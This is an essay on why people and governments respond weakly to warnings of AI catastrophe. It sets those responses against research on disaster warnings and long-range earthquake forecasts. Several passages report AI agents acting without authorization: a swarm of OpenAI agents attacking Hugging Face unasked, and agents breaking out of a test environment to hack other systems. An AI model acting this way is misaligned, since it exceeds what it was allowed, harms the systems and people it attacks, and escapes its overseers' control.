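# How the public and governments have responded to AI catastrophe warnings, compared with disaster-warning research

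## The 2023 extinction warnings and three explanations for the muted response

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Polls show widespread public worry, but few people count AI among the problems that matter most to them. Citizens and governments have responded slowly and unevenly, though the response has lately picked up. Disaster researchers are familiar with a similar pattern, in which people hear that a flood or hurricane is coming, often believe it, and stay where they are.

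Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, describe a near-term fear of misuse, in which AI helps untrained malicious people make viruses or toxins. The extinction warnings mostly concern a later danger, loss of control. Companies might give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons. A system whose aims differ from its makers' could then do unplanned damage and resist attempts to switch it off. Researchers call the work of making a system's aims match its makers' intentions *alignment*.

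### The two statements of 2023

The earlier warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, while governments would set up regulators and track the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power.

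When Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, it had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also named Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The number of signers has since reached 31,810. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause.

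The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the second statement on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signers said that reducing the risk of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signers included academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

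The March letter set out what should be done, by whom and for how long. The May statement only ranked a danger, without specifying who should do what, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. Amodei, for one, never accepted the pause. He later wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The signers' motives came under suspicion on the day the statement was released, when a Los Angeles Times (2023) headline raised the possibility of a marketing ploy.

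### Warnings since 2023

Four later warnings matter most:

- On 22 October 2025, a date that Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) fixes, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
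- In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary.
- On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed in public and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.
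- Days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

The Statement on Superintelligence drew the widest range of signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon alongside Hinton and Bengio. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Coxon's posts reached the largest audience, about 100 million people according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He and Hubinger both added a caveat that received less attention. They said that current models pose no extinction threat, but that they fear successors that improve themselves faster than people can supervise (International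 Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*).

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of pace. AI had begun helping to build the next AI faster, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

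Since 2023 the warnings have become more specific about time, but the people who issue them still disagree about the remedy. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. The July employees asked for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits on self-improvement, but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A member of the public who takes all of them seriously learns that the danger is grave, but gets no agreed advice on what should be done about it.

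### The gap

The gap is the difference between how many people say AI could be catastrophic and how many rank the risk highly or act on it. *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) illustrates how strange this is with a thought experiment in which engineers find a way to make nuclear power cheap and abundant, but with a 10 percent chance of killing all human life within 50 years. Wiggins thinks most people would hold off. Hubinger's figure for AI is at least as high over a much shorter period, yet development continues.

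The comparison is imperfect because Wiggins's example gives the reader an agreed estimate of 10 percent, while there is no agreed figure for AI. Wiggins leaves aside whether the real estimates are reasonable, and people hear one number from Hubinger and far lower ones from other forecasters. Someone can also believe that AI could be catastrophic and still worry more about rent without contradiction. It would be premature to call the gap an error before explaining it.

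Some politicians have responded publicly. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that in the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, told Washington to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. President Donald Trump said he was not concerned.

### Why disaster research is a natural yardstick

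Since the mid-twentieth century, social scientists have interviewed survivors of floods, tornadoes and hurricanes about what they had heard beforehand, whether they believed it and what they did next. Much of this work concerns people who were warned in time but delayed or did nothing. It is the largest body of evidence on how people respond when experts warn them of a danger they cannot yet see.

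Disaster-warning research fits the AI warnings imperfectly. A hurricane warning comes from an agency with no commercial stake in the hazard, whereas some of the people who signed the AI warnings run companies that build AI. A hurricane warning also names a stretch of coast and a day, and people can usually evacuate inland. The AI warnings most resemble the *long-range warning*, which concerns harm that may be years away with no firm date, such as a forecast that a major earthquake will probably strike a region within a few decades. Even then, the harm is local, help can come from outside, and researchers can interview survivors afterward, none of which would be true of human extinction.

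Several terms still carry over, including *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. It is distinct from what they think of the issue when asked. Asking poll respondents whether AI could end humanity prompts them to think about AI, while asking them to name the country's most important problem does not, so honest answers to the two questions can differ greatly.

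*Protective action* is anything a warned person can do to reduce the harm, such as evacuating or storing water before a storm, or voting or lobbying in response to a political risk. *Efficacy* is the belief that an action would work (response efficacy) and that one is able to take it (self-efficacy). A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the other. For example, a family without a car may be certain that leaving the coast would save them but not believe they can leave.

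*Milling* is the pause after a warning in which people seek confirmation and watch what others do, for example by phoning relatives, trying another channel or checking whether the neighbours are packing. It can be sensible, but it can also use up the time people had to leave. The *cry-wolf effect* is a drop in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. The attack on Hugging Face may be one, though Amodei concedes that it is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

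### Three explanations

Some explain the muted response by normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of danger as ordinary and to expect life to go on as before. In *How Do You Think About the End of the World?*, a column published in Arabic, Soumaya Keynes reasons that people may underrate the likelihood of human extinction because they have never witnessed it. She expects this, combined with a preference for the status quo, to lead to inaction. She notes that AI agents recently broke out of a test environment and hacked other systems, but that people may feel indifferent because their own email was not hacked. An editorial in The Indian Express, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, also points to habit, since people have gone on watching television while living with nuclear weapons and rising seas, and AI is one more such threat. On this view, the public is mistaken to respond so little.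 Researchers dispute, however, whether normalcy bias is one distinct bias or a common name for several habits of mind.

Other people attribute the muted response to *reasonable skepticism*, which means discounting a warning because one judges the evidence, the source or the agreement among experts to be poor. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organization RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that forecasts so far apart carry little information about the world. Serazio (2026) observes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction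 also advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt. Experts also disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them and some 400 other scientists in an October 2026 letter on containing AI systems. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents primarily reflect engineering failures.

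People may also believe the warnings but find no instructions in them. The Irish Times asked, half in jest, whether there is any point in paying into a pension, and the warnings give ordinary readers little else to decide. The March 2023 letter was addressed to labs and governments, the May statement was addressed to no one, and the employees who wrote in July 2026 addressed Washington. Citizens can sign a petition, but 31,810 signatures did not produce a six-month pause, which gives people some reason to doubt that signing works. People who favour this explanation would say that the public lacks efficacy, and that worried people tend to go quiet when they have no useful step to take.

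These explanations can all be true at once, even of one person. Someone who sees nothing useful to do has little reason to weigh the evidence, and someone who distrusts AI companies is unlikely to look for ways to act on their advice. Psychology also gives reasons to expect people to fear AI. Keynes reports the statistician David Spiegelhalter's list of features that make a risk feel worse, among them that it is uncontrollable, poorly understood, new and potentially catastrophic, and AI has every feature on the list. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. Anyone who attributes the muted response to normalcy bias therefore has to explain why people would feel that things are normal in this case instead of feeling dread.

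The mixture of explanations may also differ between citizens and officials. "Nothing to do" cannot mean the same thing for a senator as for a voter, because she can draft a law, and her difficulty is whether it would work. The July employees, in the text that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked government to act. A few weeks later, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to act, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Officials may also act late for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard, and a legislature with a majority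 of worried members can still take years to pass a bill.

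## What disaster-warning theory predicts about such a warning

Disaster researchers break the response to a warning into steps, and in each of the three explanations of the gap, the response breaks down at a different step. People with normalcy bias hear the warning but do not quite believe it, or do not believe it applies to them. Reasonable skeptics consider the warning and find it weak. Others accept it but find nothing they can do about it. The theory comes partly from studies of floods, hurricanes and chemical accidents, and partly from studies of health campaigns that tried to frighten people into changing their habits.

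### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. They concluded that most people go through a sequence between a warning and a response:

1. **Hear.** The message has to reach people, and it can fail to do so even when the television is on, because some viewers never really listen.
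2. **Understand.** People attach a meaning to the message, which may not be the sender's. One person takes a flood warning to mean a wall of water, and another pictures water up to the ankles. Some people treat a 50 percent chance as a certainty and others as unlikely.
3. **Believe.** They judge whether the warning is real and accurate.
4. **Personalize.** They work out what it means for them and their families. Someone can believe that a flood is coming and still expect it to miss their street.
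5. **Decide.** They do what seems best to them, which may look irrational to an expert. Circumstances can still get in the way, as when a family means to leave but cannot find the cat.
6. **Confirm.** They check the warning against another source.

Confirming comes last in the list, but people do it throughout. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third, is to look for confirmation. This search is called milling, and people do less of it when the warning is specific and officials repeat it often.

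The sequence has exceptions. A teenager may evacuate to skip school, for example, or an older woman may leave only because her daughter insists. Nobody had tested the sequence as a whole. Mileti and Sorensen pieced it together from studies that each measured a few factors, mostly with simple statistics, and they call it a hypothesis rather than a scientific fact.

With AI, hearing the warning is probably not the main obstacle, given how widely Coxon's posts spread. Understanding it may be harder, because people have no everyday experience of judging a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Confirming it looks hardest. During a flood warning, people can see heavy rain or a neighbour loading a car, and Mileti and Sorensen find that such cues help people take the warning seriously. People who look for signs of an AI catastrophe will mostly find chatbots that help with email, colleagues who carry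 on as usual and experts who contradict one another.

### What a good warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen consider the message itself one of the most important influences on whether people protect themselves. They want it to cover five things:

- **Source.** Officials should make clear who is warning, and preferably a mixed group should do it, because no single source is credible to everyone. A mayor who has just conferred with university scientists, the weather service and the Red Cross is in a good position.
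- **Hazard.** People need a physical description. If a dam may break, they should learn how high and how fast the water will come, because then the advice makes sense to them.
- **Place.** People need to know whether they are inside the danger zone.
- **Time.** They need to know how long they have.
- **What to do.** The advice has to be concrete. "Get to high ground" is too vague, because one person's high ground is another's low ground, so Mileti and Sorensen suggest "ground higher than the top of City Hall".

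They call it inadequate to tell people about a risk without telling them what to do for their safety.

The table scores three AI warnings against this list: the May 2023 statement, the March 2023 pause letter and Coxon's resignation posts. The scores are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Element | Statement, May 2023 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Coxon, September 2026 |
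|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes: hundreds of named signers from many fields | Yes: named signers and a nonprofit | Yes: a named insider, though only one at first |
| Hazard | Partly: extinction, but no account of how | Partly: any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Partly: future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise |
| Place | Implied: everywhere | Implied: everywhere | Implied: everywhere |
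| Time | No | No date for the harm; at least six months for the pause | Partly: by the end of the decade |
| What to do | No | Yes for laboratories and governments; nothing for the public | Partly: a temporary ban that citizens cannot impose |

The May statement is strongest in its choice of source. The Center for AI Safety brought together philosophers, economists, legal scholars and physicists with AI researchers, which is close to the mixed panel that Mileti and Sorensen recommend. The statement does badly on nearly everything else, partly because its 22 words leave a lot of gaps. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Mileti and Sorensen advise against short warnings. They say people facing a possible catastrophe want more information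 than they get, and when a message is brief, they fill the gaps from friends, superstitions and prejudices.

The organizers, however, wanted to make the risk easier to talk about, not to tell people how to protect themselves. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which explains that experts found it difficult to voice their worst concerns and that the organizers hoped to open up discussion. In the announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, they hoped to move extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming eccentric. A short sentence signed by famous people was a sensible choice for that purpose. But Hendrycks also wanted to reach ordinary people. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that he told the Australian broadcaster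 ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement did tell the public the stakes, but not what to do about them.

The pause letter called for an action that only laboratories and governments could take, so a teacher or a nurse could at most ask somebody else to act. Mileti and Sorensen describe a similar habit in the agencies that handle disaster warnings. Each agency passes the information to the next and considers its work done, so warning the people in danger becomes "someone else's job".

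Coxon's warning is the most specific about time, which should make it easier to believe and act on, but its date could pass without a catastrophe. Mileti and Sorensen worry about false alarms less than most officials do. They report that about 70 percent of hurricane evacuation warnings turn out to be false alarms for the people who receive them, and that the public tolerates this when it hears a good reason for the miss. If they are right, an uneventful 2030 need not discredit later AI warnings, as long as the warners explain why they were wrong.

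### The questions people ask about the threat and the action

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, give as much weight to what people think of the available actions as to what they think of the danger. In their model, people work through a series of questions. A homeowner in an earthquake zone first asks whether there is a real threat she needs to pay attention to, then whether she needs to protect herself from it. If she answers yes to both, she asks what she could do, such as bolting the house to its foundation or storing water. She compares the options with one another and with carrying on as normal. Finally, she asks whether she has to act now. Whenever she cannot give a clear yes or no, she looks for more information, and if the warning is ambiguous enough, she can keep searching until it is too late.

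An ordinary reader of the May 2023 statement may well answer yes to the first question and perhaps to the second, but she would have trouble working out what she could do. People usually work this out from their own knowledge of the hazard, what their neighbours are doing or the warning itself. But people cannot escape AI by evacuating, the neighbours are not visibly doing anything, and the signers did not say what readers could do.

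A reader who thinks of something to do, such as writing to her representative, still has to decide whether to do it this week. Lindell and Perry think procrastination is worst for long-range warnings, such as a prediction of a 67 percent chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years, because nobody can give even an approximate deadline. After the first ash and steam eruptions at Mount St. Helens, many people nearby turned on the radio four or more times a day. But people who hear of a danger with no date watch passively, and they tend to keep watching until it is close or has arrived. On this account, the public could take the AI warnings seriously for years while appearing to ignore them.

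Supporters of two of the explanations can cite Lindell and Perry. They write that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as "normal" despite evidence that they are not, which is close to a definition of normalcy bias. But they also read the research as showing that poor responses to disasters come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. If that holds for AI, better warnings would help more than trying to correct the public's psychology.

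Several other parts of the model bear on the gap:

- **The action can matter more than the threat.** Lindell and Perry borrow from social psychology the finding that people's attitude to an act predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the thing the act is about. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* supports this. 

Researchers telephoned 400 residents of a petrochemical community in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective action and of what others expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, while their perception of the threat did not. The study covers one community and measures intentions, but it suggests that raising alarm further may achieve little. People also consider who is responsible for acting. Early researchers blamed poor earthquake preparation partly on a belief that it was the federal government's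 responsibility, and people who feel responsible themselves prepare more. With AI, most people could reasonably assign that responsibility to governments and companies. Preparation is also linked to how often everyday events, conversations and news make a person think of a hazard, which Lindell and Perry call *intrusiveness*. People for whom earthquakes are more intrusive prepare more, in one study independently of how large they thought the risk was. Intrusiveness is closely related to salience, and a person can rate a danger high but rarely think of it.

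Lindell and Perry found conflicting results for some parts of the model and almost no tests of others, and they concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves.

### Fear without a remedy

Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages work in some studies and backfire in others. Witte applied the model to environmental and technological risks in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

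In the model, people make two appraisals. They first judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether they can avert the danger. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, and otherwise they control their fear instead. Witte's example is someone who learns of a risk of skin cancer. She buys sunscreen if she believes it works, but stops thinking about skin cancer if she believes it is too late for her.

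Witte calls the moment when the threat begins to outweigh efficacy the *critical point*. When efficacy is high, people never reach it, and a scarier message produces more action. When efficacy is low, they reach it at once. In between, a scarier message produces more action until people reach the critical point, and then they give up. A warner who raises the threat without offering a remedy can therefore make people less likely to act.

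Witte suggests that dreaded and poorly understood technologies, such as nuclear reactors and DNA technology, are high in threat and low in efficacy, though she admits the fit is imperfect. AI catastrophe has the same features, so the model would predict fear control. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll Witte cites, taken near two French nuclear sites, 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

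People can also stay silent because they never felt threatened. In 1988 US health and environmental officials urged about 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes were safer than average. An inactive public could resemble the people who ignored radon or the people who could not bear to think about skin cancer. People who feel no threat need a more convincing account of it, while frightened people need something they can do about it.

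The model also makes the three explanations harder to tell apart. Witte lists avoidance, denial and a feeling of being manipulated among the ways people control fear. Denial looks like normalcy bias, and the feeling of being manipulated looks like skepticism. Someone who calls the extinction warnings a sales pitch may have weighed the evidence or may be frightened, and the reasons they give will not always show which.

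One part of the model applies poorly to AI warnings. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as fear control, since the protesters are reacting against the message instead of protecting themselves. But when only governments or companies can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the few protective actions open to citizens.

### Where the analogy with disasters fails

The theory is harder to apply to AI warnings because they give no date. Mileti and Sorensen count anything over two days as a very long lead time, and they worry about keeping people's attention when a hurricane stalls and a 24-hour warning stretches to 72 hours. AI warnings have to hold attention for years. The closest disasters in their classification are slow ones with unclear effects, such as Love Canal, the New York neighbourhood where chemical waste was buried near homes. For these, they stress agreement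 on who decides, steady updates and ways to resolve conflict, and say less about getting individuals to move.

People who live closer to a river tend to feel more at risk from floods and take more precautions. Extinction would not be confined to a place, so everyone is equally exposed. That ought to make the warning personal for everyone, but it also removes the contrast that helps people see that a warning is meant for them in particular.

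The hardest difference to account for is that only collective action can reduce the harm. Mileti and Sorensen name three ways to protect oneself: take shelter, move away, or block the impact, for instance by sandbagging a river. Only the last has an equivalent here, and one person's effort achieves little unless thousands of others join in. A citizen can believe that a treaty would work but that her own letter would not affect whether anyone signs one. Lindell and Perry expect people to avoid actions that require cooperation, but the correlations so far are small and statistically insignificant, perhaps because researchers mostly studied cheap household precautions. Applying the theory to AI therefore goes well beyond the evidence for it.

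Some of the people who warn of AI catastrophe also build the systems they warn about. Lindell and Perry find that people prepare more when they regard a source as expert, trustworthy and responsible for protecting them. AI executives are clearly experts, and their responsibility for protecting the public is hard to dispute, but their commercial interest makes them harder to trust. Their conduct can also weaken their warnings. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of officials who tell a town to evacuate while keeping its children in the local schools. Similarly, when an executive warns of extinction but keeps training larger models, both complacent and careful listeners could conclude that the danger cannot be so great.

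### What each explanation predicts

Subject to those limits, the explanations imply different results for five things that pollsters and experimenters can observe. The last column marks results that would fit more than one explanation.

| Observation | Normalcy bias | Reasonable skepticism | Nothing to do | Fits more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of harm | Low, above all for harm to oneself | Low or unsure, in line with forecasts the person trusts | High, with little action | A low figure fits all three, since fear can produce denial |
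| Visible incident | Little change; people see an ordinary hack | Worry changes as far as the incident is evidence of catastrophe | Worry rises and action does not | No change after a minor incident fits normalcy bias and skepticism |
| Offer of a credible action | Little change | Little change | Worried people take it up | Uptake of something cheap or useful anyway fits all three |
| Knowledge of AI | Informed people worry more | Informed people follow the evidence, in either direction | Knowing how to influence policy matters more than knowing AI | More worry among the informed fits normalcy bias and skepticism |
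| Expert dissent | People seize on the reassuring experts | Belief falls with dissent and rises with agreement | Dissent about the remedy matters most | Lower belief after dissent fits normalcy bias and skepticism |

Stated probability is the easiest of these to measure and among the least informative. Even a high figure does not rule out normalcy bias, because a person can put the chance at 20 percent but fail to personalize the risk, meaning she never applies it to her own life. To detect this, a pollster would also have to ask about the respondent's own family and lifetime.

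Only a serious incident would help show which explanation is right. According to Lindell and Perry, experiencing a hazard, either personally or through friends and co-workers, makes people expect more harm from it. The attack on Hugging Face gave almost nobody such an experience, so a calm public reaction to it is consistent with every explanation in the table. If people became much more worried after a harmful incident and still did nothing, a lack of useful actions would be the likelier reason.

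Researchers can distinguish bias from reasonable skepticism by testing how people respond to both more and less disagreement among experts. If disagreement makes a reasonable skeptic less worried, then learning that experts have come to agree on the danger should raise her worry about as readily. Someone protecting a sense of normality should be reassured by the disagreement but find a reason to discount the agreement.

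The clearest test is to offer people an action, because only the third explanation implies that worried people are waiting for one. Before interpreting a refusal, an experimenter would need to check that participants thought the action could work, since people who ignore another petition may be complacent or may remember that the last one changed nothing.

The predictions differ for officials because they have more options than the public. If officials hesitate because they lack a workable action, the theory predicts that they will first adopt measures one government can take alone, such as reporting rules, and stall on those that need rivals to cooperate. Skeptical officials would fund testing and research before restricting anything. Officials with normalcy bias would do little of either until something visibly went wrong.

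## Field studies of long-range disaster warnings

People who hear a long-range warning tend to worry but do little, even when the danger is as familiar as an earthquake. The closest cases to the AI warnings are three American earthquake warnings: a 1976 warning for Los Angeles that gave no date, a precise scientific forecast in 1985 for the tiny settlement of Parkfield, California, and a baseless prediction in 1990 for the central Mississippi valley. They give a rough idea of how much worry without action is normal, and so of how much of the gap between worry and action over AI needs a special explanation.

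### The Southern California uplift

On 13 February 1976 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced that the ground had risen over a wide area around Palmdale, near Los Angeles. Seismologists did not know whether the uplift was a sign of a coming earthquake, because ground can also rise and sink without one. If an earthquake was coming, the uplift's length of about 100 miles along the San Andreas fault suggested a magnitude of around 8. Government scientists had estimated in 1973 that an earthquake of that size there could kill as many as 12,000 people. In April a state commission declared the uplift a threat to public safety. Like most of the AI warnings, this one came from credible experts who feared a catastrophe, admitted their uncertainty and could not give a date.

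A year later Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1979), in *Earthquake Threat*, interviewed 1,450 adults in their homes, chosen to represent Los Angeles County. The interviewers first said only that they were studying local problems, to see whether earthquakes came to mind unprompted, and asked about earthquakes directly later.

| Response | Share of the 1,450 |
|---|---|
| Named earthquakes among the region's three most important problems | 2.4% |
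| Mentioned earthquakes in answer to any of the opening questions | 6.6% |
| Very or somewhat frightened of a damaging earthquake | about 63% |
| Substantially worried about one | 49% |
| Expected one within a year | 43% |
| Had heard of the uplift | 59% |
| Had heard of it and knew it might signal an earthquake | 43% |
| Also expected damage where they lived | 25% |
| Had stored food, for any reason | about 27% |
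| Had stored water, for any reason | about 17% |

The danger of an earthquake frightened most people in Los Angeles, but they thought of crime, the cost of living, taxes and smog first. A company's marketing or an unfamiliar technology could not explain the gap between 63 percent and 2.4 percent, since an earthquake had damaged the San Fernando Valley only six years earlier. A similar gap in polls on AI would not by itself show that people secretly disbelieve the warnings.

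The public did not underrate the danger overall. Few scientists would have endorsed a forecast of a damaging earthquake within the year, yet 43 percent of respondents expected one. Normalcy bias fits better at a later step between hearing a warning and acting on it, because many people who understood the uplift did not expect damage to their own neighbourhood. But the largest drop-off came at the first step, as two in five adults had never heard of the uplift after a year of front-page stories.

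The interviewers also asked about sixteen recommended precautions. More than a quarter of respondents lacked a working flashlight and 45 percent had no working battery radio, and most of those who owned these items had them for reasons other than earthquakes. One in 59 had attended a neighbourhood meeting about earthquakes. But nearly half of those with children at home had taught them what to do in an earthquake, which costs nothing and is clearly a parent's responsibility. Ninety percent thought it important to spend large sums on enforcing building codes, but when they had to choose, more than twice as many favoured spending on schools, police or hospitals as on earthquake safety.

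#### Who prepared, and what the others were waiting for

The final report, *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* (Turner, Nigg and colleagues, 1980), compares prepared households with unprepared ones. Talking about preparedness with family was the strongest correlate of being prepared. Preparedness rose with fear up to a point, but the most frightened fifth had done less. That fits Witte's account of fear without a remedy, though a single survey cannot show whether fear stopped these people from preparing or being unprepared frightened them.

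Another result fits Witte less well. Frightened people were more likely than others to expect an earthquake and to want scientists to publish predictions. If they had been coping through denial, they should have played down the danger and avoided news of it. The people who felt least fear were often fatalists. Three in five respondents agreed that earthquakes would cause widespread death and damage whatever anyone did, and about a third thought that nothing would help. Fatalists prepared less, as a theory of efficacy would predict, but they were calm rather than frightened.

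Turner and colleagues made their most useful finding by accident, when they asked people after a moderate earthquake on New Year's Day 1979 whether anyone had predicted it. From the way respondents explained their answers, the researchers realized that many, perhaps most, had taken the earlier announcements as preliminary. These respondents assumed that scientists would issue a second, short-term warning when the time came to act, but scientists and officials had no such plan. Someone who thinks this way can believe a warning completely and still feel prudent doing nothing. People could easily make the same assumption about AI and expect experts to warn them again, more urgently, when it matters.

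Four rounds of telephone interviews, about five months apart, followed the original survey. Fear and the expectation of an imminent earthquake fell during the first half-year and then levelled off. Preparedness had jumped by mid-1977, perhaps because clubs, workplaces and schools had been holding meetings about earthquakes, and it dropped back once the meetings stopped. Most of the 135 groups that Turner and colleagues traced held only one meeting. Those that held more already had a reason to care about emergencies, among them the Mormon Church, which teaches self-sufficiency, and amateur radio clubs. The 1979 earthquake made people more afraid of a bigger one, but hardly anyone did more than review the family's plans.

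Organizations were slower to respond than the public. Most of their representatives said that existing plans would cover any earthquake. Los Angeles had been considering since 1975 whether to make owners strengthen old masonry buildings that were likely to collapse, and the uplift gave supporters a new argument. In a follow-up survey of 977 residents, 41 percent wanted such buildings closed until they were safe, and another 47 percent wanted warning signs on them. Theatre owners, churches and landlords objected. The city council dropped the proposal for signs in early 1977, put the matter off for two years and passed a weaker ordinance in January 1981. Turner and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to owners facing a certain cost to prepare for an earthquake that was only possible.

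The study has weaknesses that its designers acknowledge. They had no survey from before the announcement, and a devastating earthquake in Guatemala had filled the news nine days earlier, so they cannot isolate the effect of announcing the uplift. The figures on preparation are also self-reported. The uplift itself may not have existed. According to *The Palmdale Bulge*, a history on a private website and not a strong source, geologists came to suspect that bending light had distorted the survey measurements, and scientific papers on the subject dwindled in the 1980s. The great earthquake has not occurred, so residents who did not prepare lost nothing, although they could not have known that in 1977.

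### The Parkfield prediction

Parkfield offered a cleaner test because the forecast specified a place, a magnitude, a probability and a deadline. Roeloffs and Langbein's *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* reports that moderate earthquakes had struck there six times since 1857, on average every 22 years and most recently in 1966. Scientists reasoned that another was due around 1988. According to USGS, the official announcement gave a 90 percent probability of a magnitude 5.5 to 6.0 earthquake between 1985 and 1993. California's emergency office then mailed a brochure to more than 122,000 households in the region. It covered the hazard, the prediction, a possible short-term warning and ways to prepare, which is most of what Mileti and Sorensen recommend.

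Mileti, who co-wrote that advice, also led the study of how residents responded. According to the grant database Grantome, the plan was to mail questionnaires to 1,200 households in three communities. Mileti and Fitzpatrick report that residents of Coalinga, Paso Robles and Taft remembered the prediction and liked both the brochure and the scientists' involvement. Their sense of the risk changed in almost the same way in all three towns.

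Mileti and Fitzpatrick suspect that people may have simply reduced the risk to "it will happen" or "it won't". If so, when experts argue over whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent or 10 percent, much of their audience ignores the difference. However, the Parkfield results are more informative about memory and approval than about action, and they come from three small towns that faced a moderate earthquake, where few people had reason to think their lives depended on the forecast.

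LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* recounts how the prediction window closed in January 1993 without the expected earthquake. Roeloffs and Langbein, both of the USGS, concede that the most confident estimates had been too simple. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Parkfield in September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed. The scientists had correctly identified the danger despite getting the date wrong, so it would have been a mistake to conclude in 1993 that Parkfield was safe.

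### Iben Browning's date in December

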